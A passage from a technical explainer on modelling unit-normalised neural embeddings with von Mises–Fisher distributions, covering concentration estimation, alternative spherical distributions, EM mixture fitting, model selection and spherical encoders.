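The second derivation doesn't by itself justify vMF clusters for a roughly Gaussian cloud of embeddings, because nobody conditions embeddings on having unit length. Conditioning would discard every vector whose length isn't one. An encoder with a unit-norm constraint keeps every vector and divides it by its length, and so does an analyst who scales the embeddings of a finished model. Statisticians call this projecting onto the hypersphere.

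The two operations can give very different results. A draw from the Gaussian in d dimensions has a typical length of √(‖m‖² + dσ²), so after division its average cosine with the mean direction is about ‖m‖/√(‖m‖² + dσ²). The table shows one cloud in 768 dimensions at three sizes.

| ‖m‖ | σ | Typical length | κ = ‖m‖/σ² | Average cosine after conditioning | Average cosine after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
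| 0.5 | 1/32 | 1 | 512 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 2 | 256 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 32 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Dividing each draw by its length removes the effect of the cloud's size, so the last column doesn't change. Conditioning keeps only the draws of length one, which are typical in the first row and very rare in the last. The formula κ = ‖m‖/σ² therefore gives the concentration of normalised embeddings only when their typical length was close to one before normalisation.

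Conditioning and projection also give distributions of different shapes, as described in *An elliptically symmetric angular Gaussian distribution* (Paine, Preston and colleagues, 2017). Conditioning a general Gaussian on unit length gives the Fisher–Bingham family, which includes the vMF distribution. Projecting it onto the unit sphere gives the angular Gaussian, or projected normal, distribution, whose density integrates the Gaussian along each ray from the origin instead of using only its value at length one.

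In practice, this matters very little if the original Gaussian has the same variance in every direction. For the cloud in the table, the cosines with the mean direction have a standard deviation of about 0.025 after projection, against 0.024 for the vMF distribution with the same average cosine. It would take a lot of data to tell the two distributions apart. But if the variances are unequal, projection generally produces an elongated cluster that no vMF distribution can match. The more important assumption is therefore that a cluster spreads equally in all directions around its centre, which neither the division nor the unit-norm constraint guarantees.

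Modelling unit-length embeddings with vMF distributions is a legitimate choice, but it needs support from data. *Probabilistic Spherical Discriminant Analysis* (2022) notes that length normalisation projects embeddings onto the hypersphere, then replaces the Gaussians of an older model with vMF distributions. The projected normal is another option, and *Learning Representations on the Unit Sphere* (2023) derives its density for use with neural representations. When an encoder is trained under a unit-norm constraint, its training objective may push clusters towards a vMF shape, but that shape would then come from the objective rather than the constraint.

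### Estimating the concentration

Fitting a single vMF distribution to n unit vectors begins with their average. Its direction is the estimate of μ, and its length is the mean resultant length:

R̄ = ‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖ / n

The mean resultant length R̄ equals the average cosine between the vectors in a cluster and their mean direction. Its square is approximately the average cosine between two different members of the cluster, so if R̄ = 0.5, the members' cosine similarity with one another averages only about 0.25.

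The maximum-likelihood estimate of κ is the value at which the average of the vMF distribution has the same length as the average of the data:

I_(d/2)(κ) / I_(d/2−1)(κ) = R̄

No simple formula solves this equation exactly. Banerjee and colleagues, in their work on vMF mixtures, proposed the approximation

κ ≈ R̄(d − R̄²) / (1 − R̄²),

which is very accurate in high dimensions. López-Custodio (2024), in *A cheat sheet for probability distributions of orientational data*, gives bounds showing that the true solution lies between R̄(d − 2)/(1 − R̄²) and R̄d/(1 − R̄²). For R̄ = 0.5 in 768 dimensions, that is between 510.7 and 512. A couple of steps of Newton's method can refine the value further.

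A different estimator helps to explain the approximation. Mardia describes one that needs no Bessel functions and loses only a moderate amount of precision. If θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and a known mean direction, the estimate is

κ = (d − 1) Σ cos θᵢ / Σ sin² θᵢ.

In high dimensions, all members of a vMF cluster have a cosine with μ close to R̄, so each sin² θᵢ is close to 1 − R̄². The estimate then becomes (d − 1)R̄/(1 − R̄²), which is close to the approximation above. The factor d − 1 is the number of dimensions in which members can scatter away from μ, so κ grows with d even if the angles stay the same.

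*Minimum message length estimation of mixtures of multivariate Gaussian and von Mises-Fisher* (2015) warns that the common approximations for these estimates are unreliable for small samples.

### The same κ in different dimensions

Take a cluster whose members have an average cosine of 0.5 with their mean direction. In three dimensions the approximation gives

κ ≈ 0.5 × (3 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 1.8

and in 768 dimensions it gives

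κ ≈ 0.5 × (768 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 512.

The next table adds the 64 dimensions of AlphaEarth and two other values of R̄.

| R̄ | κ in 3 dimensions | κ in 64 dimensions | κ in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 43 | 512 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 299 | 3,634 |

A κ of 10 means a tight cluster in three dimensions but an almost uniform scatter in 768, because a high-dimensional sphere has very little surface near any given point. The amount of surface at an angle θ from μ is proportional to sin^(d−2) θ, so for d = 768 almost all of it lies near 90 degrees. To keep a cluster's members around 60 degrees from μ, the density has to rise steeply towards μ. With κ = 512, it is about 10^111 times higher at μ than at 60 degrees, yet almost no members lie near μ because there is so little surface there. About 95% of members have a cosine with μ between 0.45 and 0.55, or an angle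 of roughly 57 to 63 degrees.

In three dimensions, a cluster with the same R̄ instead has members at all angles, and about 14% of them are more than 90 degrees from the mean direction. So R̄ doesn't fully describe how the angles are distributed, but it is always the average cosine of the angle to the mean direction.

A cluster with an average angle of 60 degrees is loose but still very distinct, because a cosine of 0.5 is far above the 0.04 or so that chance typically produces in 768 dimensions. However, its mean direction does not resemble a typical member of the cluster.

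Chance also affects the estimate of κ more in high dimensions. *Directional Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent via von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (2018) drew between 1,000 and 3,000 vectors from a uniform distribution, where the true κ is 0, and found that the estimated κ rose with the dimension. This happens because n random directions don't cancel exactly. They leave an R̄ of about 1/√n in any dimension, which makes the estimate of κ about d/√n. For 1,000 uniform vectors, that is roughly 0.1 in three dimensions and 24 in 768. The paper concludes that nobody should compare κ across network architectures with different numbers of parameters, and *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) also warns against comparisons across dimensions.

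Comparing κ within one embedding space is safer. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the approximation above to measure the diversity of sets of ice-crystal embeddings, where a lower κ indicates more diversity. R̄ together with the number of members is more informative than κ when comparing encoders with different output dimensions.

### Shapes that the family rules out

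A vMF cluster is round, with one centre. Clusters on a sphere can take several other shapes, and statisticians have distributions for most of them. In the table, every density except the last is proportional to the exponential of the expression in the second column.

| Distribution | Expression | Shape | Parameters | In 3 dimensions | In 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vMF | κ μ·x | round | d | 3 | 768 |
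| Watson | κ (μ·x)² | two opposite ends, or a belt if κ is negative | d | 3 | 768 |
| Bingham–Mardia | −κ (μ·x − ν)² | ring | d + 1 | 4 | 769 |
| Small-sphere | −κ₀ (μ₀·x − ν)² + κ₁ μ₁·x | arc | 2d | 6 | 1,536 |
| Bingham | xᵀBx | two opposite ends, each possibly elongated | (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 | 5 | 295,295 |
| Kent | κ μ·x + xᵀAx | elongated | (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 | 5 | 295,295 |
| Elliptical angular Gaussian | (projected Gaussian) | elongated | (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 | 5 | 295,295 |

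A single vMF distribution is a poor fit for a cluster with two opposite ends. If half of the cluster's members gather tightly around μ and the other half around −μ, their average is close to zero. The fitted κ is then also near zero, so the distribution is almost uniform even though the cluster is highly structured. The Watson distribution fits such a cluster with no extra parameters, but it treats x and −x as equivalent. That is appropriate only if the two ends belong together, for example as the extremes of one scale.

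Curved clusters arise when something rotates. *Small sphere distributions for directional data with application to medical imaging* (Kim, Huckemann and colleagues, 2017) models directions attached to the surfaces of organs. When an organ bends or twists, these directions move along arcs of a common family of circles. The paper's distribution combines a ring with a vMF term that concentrates it on one part of the ring, and has about twice as many parameters as a vMF distribution.

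Elongated clusters are probably the most important case for embeddings. A single cluster can be long and thin even in a whitened collection. Paine and colleagues tested 33 estimates of the historic position of the Earth's magnetic pole for elongation, and the elongated model fitted significantly better than the round one (p < 0.001). The 33 points were enough to detect elongation because they lay on an ordinary sphere and the elongated model had only two extra parameters.

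In 768 dimensions, an elongated cluster needs 295,295 parameters, far more than even a few thousand embeddings can determine. A model with 500 such clusters would have about 148 million parameters, compared with 384,000 for 500 vMF clusters. The Kent and Bingham distributions also have normalising constants that are hard to compute. *Elliptically symmetric distributions for directional data of arbitrary dimension* (2022) points out that the constant for the elliptical angular Gaussian is much easier to compute. Paine and colleagues found this distribution nearly indistinguishable from the Kent distribution on ordinary spheres, but it has just as many parameters.

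Fitting takes a lot of computation even in moderate dimensions. *Model-based clustering for spherical and hyper-spherical data using elliptically symmetric distributions* (Perdikis, Alharbi and Tsagris, 2026) therefore first reduces higher-dimensional data to an ordinary sphere and then fits elongated clusters there. One test used measurements of 6,497 Portuguese wines, each red or white. A model with round clusters (spherical Cauchy distributions, not vMF) found 13 clusters in the original data, while two models with elongated clusters found the correct number, 2, in the reduced data.

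The round model also found 2 clusters once the data had been reduced, so the lower count in this contrast came from the reduction rather than the elongated shape. A fairer comparison uses the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance). The round model scored 0.476 and the two elongated models scored 0.546 and 0.700. Elongated clusters did help, but it also matters which elongated model is used. On 1,000 earthquake locations near Fiji, the same two elongated models found 4 and 7 clusters.

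The vMF distribution is often the only practical choice for embeddings, but it may not fit them well. An analyst can check the fit by measuring how much a cluster varies in each direction perpendicular to μ. In a vMF cluster with R̄ = 0.5 in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation should be about 0.031 in every such direction. Real samples vary by chance, so the analyst should compare the cluster with artificial samples of the same size drawn from the fitted distribution. If a few directions in the real cluster have much more variance than any in the artificial ones, the cluster is elongated, and a mixture may have to cover it with several components that don't correspond to separate concepts.

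### Ring-shaped prototypes

Rings have attracted some interest in interpretable image classification. ProtoPNet-style classifiers compare image patches with learned prototypes and base their decision on the similarities, so a person can see which training patches a bird's wing resembled. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prototype called HyperPG, which consists of an anchor direction, a preferred cosine and a width. A patch scores highest when its cosine with the anchor equals the preferred value, and the score falls off on both sides like a Gaussian. Unless the preferred cosine is 1 or −1, the best-scoring directions form a ring around the anchor.

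HyperPG has the same shape as the Bingham–Mardia distribution from 1978, but it normalises its score over the range of possible cosines instead of the surface of the hypersphere. In the 128 dimensions that Li and colleagues use, it is therefore a similarity score and not a probability density on the sphere. When the preferred cosine is 1, HyperPG is similar to a vMF distribution but has a flatter peak, although Li and colleagues say that the two correspond.

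The comparison uses three image encoders on 200 bird species, and one encoder (ResNet50) on 196 car models and 102 kinds of flowers. The table gives the percentage of test images each classifier labelled correctly.

| Prototype | Birds, ResNet50 | Birds, DenseNet121 | Birds, ViT-B16 | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 79.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Gaussian | 61.1 | 45.9 | 4.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
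| Cosine | 71.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| HyperPG | 74.3 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 79.0 | 87.8 |

Prototypes based on Euclidean distance did worst, scoring 33.6% on birds with DenseNet121, 36.2% on cars and 15.0% on flowers. Most of the improvement comes from switching to direction. HyperPG adds another 2 to 4 points in four of the five tests and does slightly worse on cars. Li and colleagues don't report results for trained vMF prototypes, which would have an adjustable width but no ring, so it's unclear whether HyperPG's gain comes from the ring or from letting each prototype set its own width.

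A ring is more like a vMF cluster in high dimensions than it is on an ordinary sphere. In 768 dimensions, a vMF cluster with κ = 512 has nearly all its points at about 60 degrees from the centre, spread evenly around it, just like a ring with a preferred cosine of 0.5. The ring model adds separate control over the angle and the width. Neither model fits a circle that lies in a single plane, which a network might produce if it arranged the months of the year in a loop.

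The ring has a drawback for interpretation that accuracy doesn't measure. Li and colleagues report that HyperPG prototypes, unlike cosine ones, did not become specific to their assigned class. This is unsurprising given the geometry. Two patches on opposite sides of a ring with a preferred cosine of 0.5 both match the prototype perfectly, but they lie 120 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of −0.5, so a person may not find anything they have in common.

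## Fitting the mixture

The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm fits the mixture when the analyst knows neither the components nor which one produced each embedding. It starts with a guess at the components and uses it to calculate which component probably produced each embedding. It then uses that result to refit each component separately, with the estimates for a single vMF distribution, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

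### The two steps

Each of the K components has a mean direction μₖ, a concentration κₖ and a weight wₖ, which is the share of the embeddings it produces. The expectation step (E-step) computes the responsibility of component k for embedding xᵢ:

rᵢₖ = wₖ C_d(κₖ) exp(κₖ μₖ·xᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ C_d(κⱼ) exp(κⱼ μⱼ·xᵢ)

The numerator is the component's weight times its density at xᵢ. Dividing by the total over all components makes the responsibilities for each embedding add up to one.

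The maximisation step (M-step) then treats responsibilities as fractional memberships, so an embedding with a responsibility of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a member. The size of component k is nₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖ, and the sum of its members is sₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖ xᵢ. The new estimates are

wₖ = nₖ / n,  μₖ = sₖ / ‖sₖ‖,  R̄ₖ = ‖sₖ‖ / nₖ,

and κₖ follows from R̄ₖ in the same way as for a single distribution.

To see why this works, write fₖ for the density of component k. For any responsibilities that add up to one for each embedding,

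Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ fₖ(xᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ log(wₖ fₖ(xᵢ) / rᵢₖ).

The left side is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the mixture accounts for the data. The E-step chooses the responsibilities that make the two sides equal. The M-step raises the right side as far as possible, and the left side can never be lower than the right, so the log-likelihood cannot fall from one round to the next. (An approximate formula for κ weakens this guarantee slightly.)

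A faster version uses hard assignment, which gives each embedding entirely to the component with the highest responsibility. Banerjee and colleagues show that this maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but the log-likelihood itself may fall in some rounds. On 19,997 newsgroup messages with 20 clusters, the hard version took 29 seconds and the soft version took 56 minutes.

Both versions go through the whole dataset in every round. In *On PyTorch Implementation of Density Estimators for von Mises-Fisher and Its Mixture*, Kim (2021) instead improves the log-likelihood by gradient steps on small batches and finds that this works about as well as EM.

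### Six points on a circle

Take points on a circle at 0, 10, 20, 90, 100 and 110 degrees. Start two components at 0 and 90 degrees, with equal weights and equal κ.

In a hard round, the first three points go to the first component and the other three to the second. The sum of the first three vectors points to 10 degrees, and

R̄ = (1 + 2 cos 10°) / 3 ≈ 0.990

κ ≈ 0.990 × (2 − 0.980) / (1 − 0.980) ≈ 50.

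The second component moves to 100 degrees and gets the same κ. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm has finished.

The soft version also needs a starting value for κ. The table shows the first component's responsibilities when both components start with κ = 2.

| Point | Hard assignment | Soft assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.88 |
| 10° | 1 | 0.84 |
| 20° | 1 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.12 |
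| 100° | 0 | 0.09 |
| 110° | 0 | 0.07 |

Each component now includes small fractions of the other group, so the means move only to 16.0 and 89.5 degrees, and the concentrations rise to 5.5 and 4.0. The higher concentrations push the next responsibilities closer to 0 or 1. The second round moves the means to 10.4 and 97.5 degrees, and they soon settle at about 10 and 100.

### Softmax and spherical k-means as special cases

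If all components have the same weight and the same κ, then wₖ and C_d(κₖ) cancel from the responsibility, leaving

rᵢₖ = exp(μₖ·xᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ·xᵢ / τ), with τ = 1/κ.

This is a softmax, the usual way for a neural network to turn scores into probabilities. The scores are cosines, and the temperature τ controls how concentrated the probability is on the highest scores. A temperature of 0.1 corresponds to κ = 10. *Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering* (2026) uses this derivation to connect its cluster assignments to a vMF mixture. Any method that applies a softmax to cosines with a fixed temperature does the same calculation, even if it wasn't designed as a mixture model.

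As κ grows, even a small difference between two cosines produces very large odds. In the limit, each embedding belongs entirely to the component with the highest cosine. The M-step still averages the members and scales the result to length one, so the algorithm becomes spherical k-means. Banerjee and colleagues point out that hard assignment with equal weights gives the same result for any shared κ, because κ doesn't affect which cosine is highest.

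Spherical k-means has no settings for weight or tightness, but as a mixture model it treats all clusters as equally common and equally tight.

### A separate concentration for each component

Real clusters may differ in tightness. Pictures of one type of aircraft might point in nearly the same direction, while pictures of street scenes scatter widely. Giving each component its own κ lets the mixture represent both, but then the normalising constant no longer cancels.

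Suppose that in 768 dimensions a tight component has κ = 512 and a loose one has κ = 256, with equal weights. Their members have average cosines of about 0.50 and 0.30 with their mean directions. An embedding has a cosine of 0.20 with the tight component's mean and 0.30 with the loose one's, so it is a typical member of the loose component. The exponential terms alone point the other way, because

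512 × 0.20 − 256 × 0.30 = 25.6,

which is odds of about 10^11 to 1 for the tight component. The ratio of the normalising constants is about e^−105, which reverses the result and gives odds of e^79 for the loose one. A program that omitted the constant would assign far too many embeddings to tight components.

Hornik and Grün (2014), in *movMF*, tested whether giving each component its own κ helps, using artificial data with three components in 300 dimensions. They compared a mixture with separate κs, a mixture with a shared κ, and spherical k-means. When the components had concentrations of 10, 200 and 100, only the mixture with separate κs did well. When the concentrations were equal but the sizes were in the ratio 1:9:10, both mixtures did considerably better than spherical k-means. When sizes and concentrations were both equal, all three methods did about equally well.

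A mixture with one κ shared by all components is a compromise between these mixtures and spherical k-means. The M-step estimates κ from a pooled mean resultant length, (1/n) Σₖ ‖sₖ‖, and the component weights can still differ.

### Why soft assignment becomes nearly hard

In high dimensions, responsibilities are usually close to 0 or 1, even when an embedding's cosines with the component mean directions are almost equal. Responsibilities are therefore a poor measure of how ambiguous an embedding is.

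Take two components with equal weights and κ = 512. If an embedding has cosines of 0.50 and 0.49 with their mean directions, the odds are

exp(512 × (0.50 − 0.49)) = e^5.12 ≈ 167 to 1,

or a responsibility of 0.994 for the first component. A cosine difference of only 0.0043 already gives odds of 9 to 1. Weights have little influence on this scale. A component that is ten times as common as another gains only as much as it would from an extra 0.0045 of cosine.

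Components can also be quite close together and still have almost no ambiguous members. If two mean directions are 26 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.9) and κ = 512, the model assigns a typical member to its own component with odds of about 10^11 to 1. Each of the 767 directions perpendicular to the mean contributes a little evidence, which the model multiplies together.

That multiplication assumes that embeddings scatter independently and equally in all those directions. If most of a real cluster's variation lies in a few directions, the model counts much the same evidence repeatedly, and its odds are too extreme. A responsibility of 0.994 therefore shouldn't be read as 99.4% confidence that the input belongs to one concept rather than the other.

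The effect is milder in fewer dimensions. Mughees and colleagues found concentrations (κ) of around 100 within each land-cover class in AlphaEarth's 64-dimensional embeddings. (Across the whole Earth, κ is close to zero, because AlphaEarth's training spreads its embeddings evenly over the sphere.) With κ = 100, a cosine difference of 0.01 gives odds of only 2.7 to 1, but 0.05 gives 148 to 1.

Even the less decisive responsibilities that Yu, Liu and colleagues report for CLIP can depend on very small differences in cosine similarity. The fruit bowl image's top two components have responsibilities of 64.7% and 24.4%. If both had κ = 512 and equal weights, their cosines with the image would differ by only 0.002.

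Soft assignment can still help EM find good clusters, because the early rounds assign points much less firmly than the last ones. Banerjee and colleagues started every component with κ = 10 and a mean direction near the average direction of all the data. The responsibilities stayed almost uniform for several rounds, then nearly all moved close to 0 or 1 within a few more. They compare this to annealing, in which a metal cools slowly enough for its atoms to settle into a good arrangement. Here 1/κ acts as the temperature, which falls as κ rises.

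The benefit was largest on small collections. One had 300 documents, 100 from each of three sources, with each document represented by 5,471 word counts. With each cluster matched to a different source, the soft version placed 297 documents correctly, the hard version 216 and spherical k-means 116. Guessing would place about 100 correctly. On the full collection of 3,893 documents, all the methods did almost equally well. The soft version's final concentrations there were between 732 and 1,003, and its assignments were practically hard.

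### Where the fit can go wrong

EM improves on a starting guess and can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the solution even though a much better one exists elsewhere. The usual remedy is to run EM from several random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Hornik and Grün use 20 starts in most of their examples.

The review *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* suggests starting the fit from the result of spherical k-means, but that result depends on its own starting centres. *A Geometric Analysis of Initialization Bias in Spherical K-means* (2026) examines this dependence for clusters with a weak signal. In the extreme case of no signal, the points are spread uniformly over the sphere. If two starting centres divide them in half, the averages of the two halves point in opposite directions, parallel to the line joining the centres. The algorithm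 then returns two opposite clusters whose positions depend on little except the starting centres.

A component can also lose all its members. Its size nₖ and sum sₖ are then both zero, so its mean direction is undefined. Hornik and Grün's software can drop components below a chosen size, so an analyst who asks for 500 components may get fewer. Other methods discourage empty clusters by penalizing unequal sizes.

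The opposite failure is a component that shrinks onto a single embedding. If μₖ equals that embedding and κₖ keeps rising, the density there grows without limit. The other components still cover the rest of the data, so the mixture's log-likelihood also grows without limit, and no maximum-likelihood fit exists. Banerjee and colleagues prevented this by capping κ at 10,000. Sharing one κ across all components also prevents it as long as there are fewer components than distinct embeddings, because a very large κ would make the embeddings with no component centered on them extremely improbable.

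Slightly larger components are harder to spot, because a few unrelated directions do not cancel out. In 768 dimensions, four orthogonal unit vectors have R̄ = 0.5, which gives κ ≈ 512. A genuine cluster of thousands of embeddings with the same R̄ has the same κ, so an analyst should check a component's size before interpreting its κ.

There are numerical problems too. Ordinary double-precision numbers range from about 10^−324 to 10^308. In 768 dimensions the Bessel function in C_d(κ) is about 10^−557 at κ = 10, so a program that computes it directly gets zero. At the other end, e^1000 is too large to store. Kim solves the problem with a library that supports arbitrary precision, and Hornik and Grün derive tight bounds for the logarithm of the constant. Yu, Liu and colleagues compute the responsibilities from

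log wₖ + κₖ μₖ·xᵢ + log C_d(κₖ).

Subtracting the largest of these values for each embedding before taking exponentials keeps the numbers in range without changing the responsibilities.

### Choosing the number of components

The likelihood cannot choose K, because adding components never lowers the best achievable value. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = −2 log L + (K(d + 1) − 1) log n

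where L is the likelihood and a lower BIC is better. Each component has d − 1 free numbers for its direction, one for κ and one for its weight. The −1 is there because the weights must add up to one.

The penalty becomes severe in high dimensions. For 10,000 embeddings in 768 dimensions, each extra component adds 769 × 9.21, or about 7,083, to the penalty, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 3,541 for BIC to favor it. That is an average of about 3.5 per embedding if the component covers 1,000 embeddings, and 35 if it covers 100. BIC can therefore miss a rare but real concept while splitting a large cluster that does not quite fit a vMF distribution.

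Hornik and Grün give a small example of such a split, using the spending of 20 single men and 20 single women on housing, food and services. They scaled each person's spending to length one, so that only the proportions mattered. A mixture with two components separated the men from the women with one mistake. A mixture with three components had a lower, and therefore better, BIC (−211.5 against −200.3), and it divided the men into two groups. The two groups may be two real kinds of spender, or one group with an irregular shape. BIC can't be used to distinguish these cases, since it only measures how well a given number of round components describes the data.

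We can also fit the mixture to part of the data and measure its likelihood on the rest. Hornik and Grün did this with 177 conference abstracts and found that between one and five components worked best. They chose two, with a shared κ. One component dealt mainly with software and the other with statistical modelling. All 15 abstracts with the keyword "user interfaces" were in the first, and 12 of the 14 with the keyword "modeling" were in the second.

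A Bayesian approach puts a prior distribution on the components. A Dirichlet process prior, for example, sets no fixed limit on the number of components but favours using few, so the data help to determine K. A prior on κ can also stop a component from shrinking onto one embedding. However, the number of components still depends partly on the prior's settings, which the analyst must choose and report.

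Fitting too many components and then merging the similar ones can also be useful. Banerjee and colleagues suggested this after clustering 400 documents, 200 from one source and 100 from each of two others. With three clusters, the soft version split the large source in two and put most of the two small ones together. With four, it returned very pure clusters, two of which were roughly halves of the large source.

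You, Shung and Giuffrè (2025), in *Learning over von Mises–Fisher Distributions via a Wasserstein-like Geometry*, developed a distance for deciding which components to merge. Its square is

θ² + (d − 1) (1/√κ₁ − 1/√κ₂)²

where θ is the angle between the mean directions, so two components are close only if they agree in both direction and tightness. On simulated data with four clusters on a circle, greedy merging from ten components recovered all four. BIC rose sharply when merging continued below four, which gave a clear signal to stop.

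### A better fit can give worse clusters

When data come from a vMF mixture, EM can recover it accurately. Banerjee and colleagues drew 5,000 points from a four-component mixture in 1,000 dimensions. The estimated mean directions all had cosines of at least 0.994 with the true ones, and the estimates of κ were within 0.6% of the true values. Real embeddings may not come from a vMF mixture, and several tests show that the mixture with the best likelihood or BIC does not always have the clusters that best match human categories.

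On 20 document collections with known classes, Hornik and Grün compared spherical k-means, a mixture with a shared κ and a mixture with a separate κ for each component. The mixture with separate κs always had the better BIC. But with 20 random starts per method, it matched the known classes slightly less well than the other two, which were about equal.

They also started the mixtures from the true classes, but random starts led to a higher likelihood in more than 95% of cases. Running EM for longer or from more starts is therefore unlikely to bring the clusters closer to the classes. The clusters may still reflect real structure in the documents that the labels don't capture, but a high likelihood is weak evidence that a cluster corresponds to a category a person would recognise.

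You et al. found a similar gap with the embeddings of a finished image model, case (a). They computed 768-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with a Vision Transformer and scaled them to length one. They then fitted vMF mixtures with 2 to 20 components, keeping the best of five runs by BIC for each number of components. They compared the clusters with the ten classes using normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match. Both k-means and spherical k-means had a higher NMI than all the vMF methods, particularly at around ten clusters.

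The paper attributes this to the vMF assumption that a cluster spreads equally in all directions. That assumption is probably wrong for these embeddings, but it doesn't explain the ranking, because spherical k-means makes it too and also treats all clusters as equally common and equally tight. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, which may favour spherical k-means. The vMF mixture's extra parameters may also have hurt its results, as they seem to have done with the documents. A mixture with a shared κ would help to separate these explanations, but You and colleagues don't report one.

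They also report silhouette scores, which compare each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The maximum is 1, and the vMF methods scored only 0.02 to 0.11. In high dimensions, a low score can simply mean that the clusters are loose. For example, two clusters in 768 dimensions with R̄ = 0.5 and mean directions at right angles hardly overlap, but members of the same cluster are typically 1.22 apart and members of different clusters 1.41 apart, which gives a silhouette of only about 0.13.

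The vMF mixture did better in Kim's test on CIFAR-10. The test belongs to case (b) because Kim trained a new encoder with a unit-norm constraint and 100 output dimensions. The encoder was half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and was trained without class labels. The table shows how well the clusters agreed with the classes.

| Method | NMI | Adjusted Rand index |
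|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.087 | 0.049 |
| vMF mixture, fitted by EM | 0.107 | 0.052 |
| vMF mixture, fitted by gradient steps | 0.107 | 0.053 |

The mixture did slightly better on both measures, but Kim doesn't report the spread across runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The baseline is ordinary k-means, which doesn't scale its centres to length one, so the test doesn't show whether the mixture would beat spherical k-means. All the scores are very low. An autoencoder has to preserve whatever helps to reconstruct the pixels, such as colour and background, and a better clustering algorithm can do little if the encoder hasn't arranged the images by class.

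## Training an encoder whose output lies on the sphere

If a model's embeddings don't fall into useful groups, an analyst can train a new encoder that arranges them better. This is case (b), in which the encoder divides every output by its length both during and after training. The new encoder usually gives much tidier clusters, but the analyst will find it harder to know how much of the tidiness comes from the original model.

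### How the normalisation layer works

Call the encoder's raw output h. The normalisation layer has nothing to learn and simply returns z = h/‖h‖. During training, the loss has a gradient g with respect to z, which is the direction of movement that would raise the loss fastest. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to h:

(g − (g·z) z) / ‖h‖

The subtraction removes the part of g that points along z, so the gradient at h is perpendicular to h. For example, if h = (3, 4), then ‖h‖ = 5 and z = (0.6, 0.8). If g = (1, 0), the gradient at h is (0.128, −0.096), and its dot product with h is zero. A small training step therefore turns h but barely changes its length. Dividing by ‖h‖ also makes longer outputs turn more slowly, which partly explains Draganov and colleagues' finding that encoders with long outputs learn slowly.

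The unit-length constraint stops the encoder from lowering a clustering loss by changing the scale of its outputs. Suppose the loss is the average squared distance between each output and its cluster centre. An unconstrained encoder can multiply every output by 0.1, which cuts the loss to 1% of its value without changing the clusters. If the loss instead favours confident responsibilities, the encoder can lower it by making its outputs longer. For example, if an output has dot products of 1 and 0.8 with two centres, a softmax gives the first centre 55%. Making the output ten times longer raises this to 88% without changing its direction. Normalisation prevents both effects, provided that the centres also have length one and the temperature is fixed. However, as Hong notes, a vMF loss ignores any information carried only by length.

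Normalisation often helps in practice. OFAG, the graph-clustering model in *Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering*, produces a unit vector for each node. Removing the normalisation lowered its mean NMI over ten datasets from 0.395 to 0.344, a bigger drop than any of the four other changes tested. In speech, *SphereVAE* (2026) reports that constraining embeddings to unit length gives tighter and better separated speaker clusters. *Hyperspherical Latents Improve Continuous-Token Autoregressive Generation* (2025) fixes the length of its embeddings to avoid problems caused by varying scale in image generation.

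Training with a vMF distribution is less reliable than dividing each embedding by its length. *Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (Abid and Furlong, 2026) compared several variational autoencoders, which add random noise to each embedding before reconstructing the input. The table shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier with 1,000 labelled examples recognised handwritten digits from the embeddings.

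| Dimensions | Gaussian noise (%) | Gaussian noise, then divided by length (%) | vMF noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 84.2 |
| 40 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 69.9 |
| 128 | 78.5 | 89.1 | did not converge |

Dividing embeddings by their length hurt performance in two dimensions, where only one angle remains, but helped in ten or more. Abid and Furlong attribute the vMF version's failure to the shrinking surface area of high-dimensional spheres. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian embeddings divided by their length lie on the same sphere and performed well.

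### Collapse

An encoder with unit-length outputs can still map every input to the same point, which minimises a loss that only rewards high cosines. Training therefore needs something to counter this collapse. CLIP's loss pushes an image's embedding away from the embeddings of other images' captions. An autoencoder has to reconstruct its input, which it can't do from a constant embedding. OFAG's loss penalises prototypes that lie close together, and removing this penalty lowered its mean NMI from 0.395 to 0.380.

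These remedies also affect the clusters. A penalty on close prototypes tends to spread them out even if the underlying categories are not equally distinct.

### TopClus

Meng and colleagues call their spherical encoder for BERT's word embeddings TopClus. Part of their case against clustering the embeddings directly is mathematical. When BERT predicts a hidden word from an embedding h, it gives word i a probability proportional to

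exp(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where eᵢ and bᵢ are a vector and a number that BERT has learned for that word. They prove that the responsibilities in a certain Gaussian mixture have the same form. The mixture has one component per vocabulary entry, and all components share a covariance matrix, so the squared terms in h cancel. They conclude that the best number of clusters is about 30,000 and that a typical choice of 100 must fit badly.

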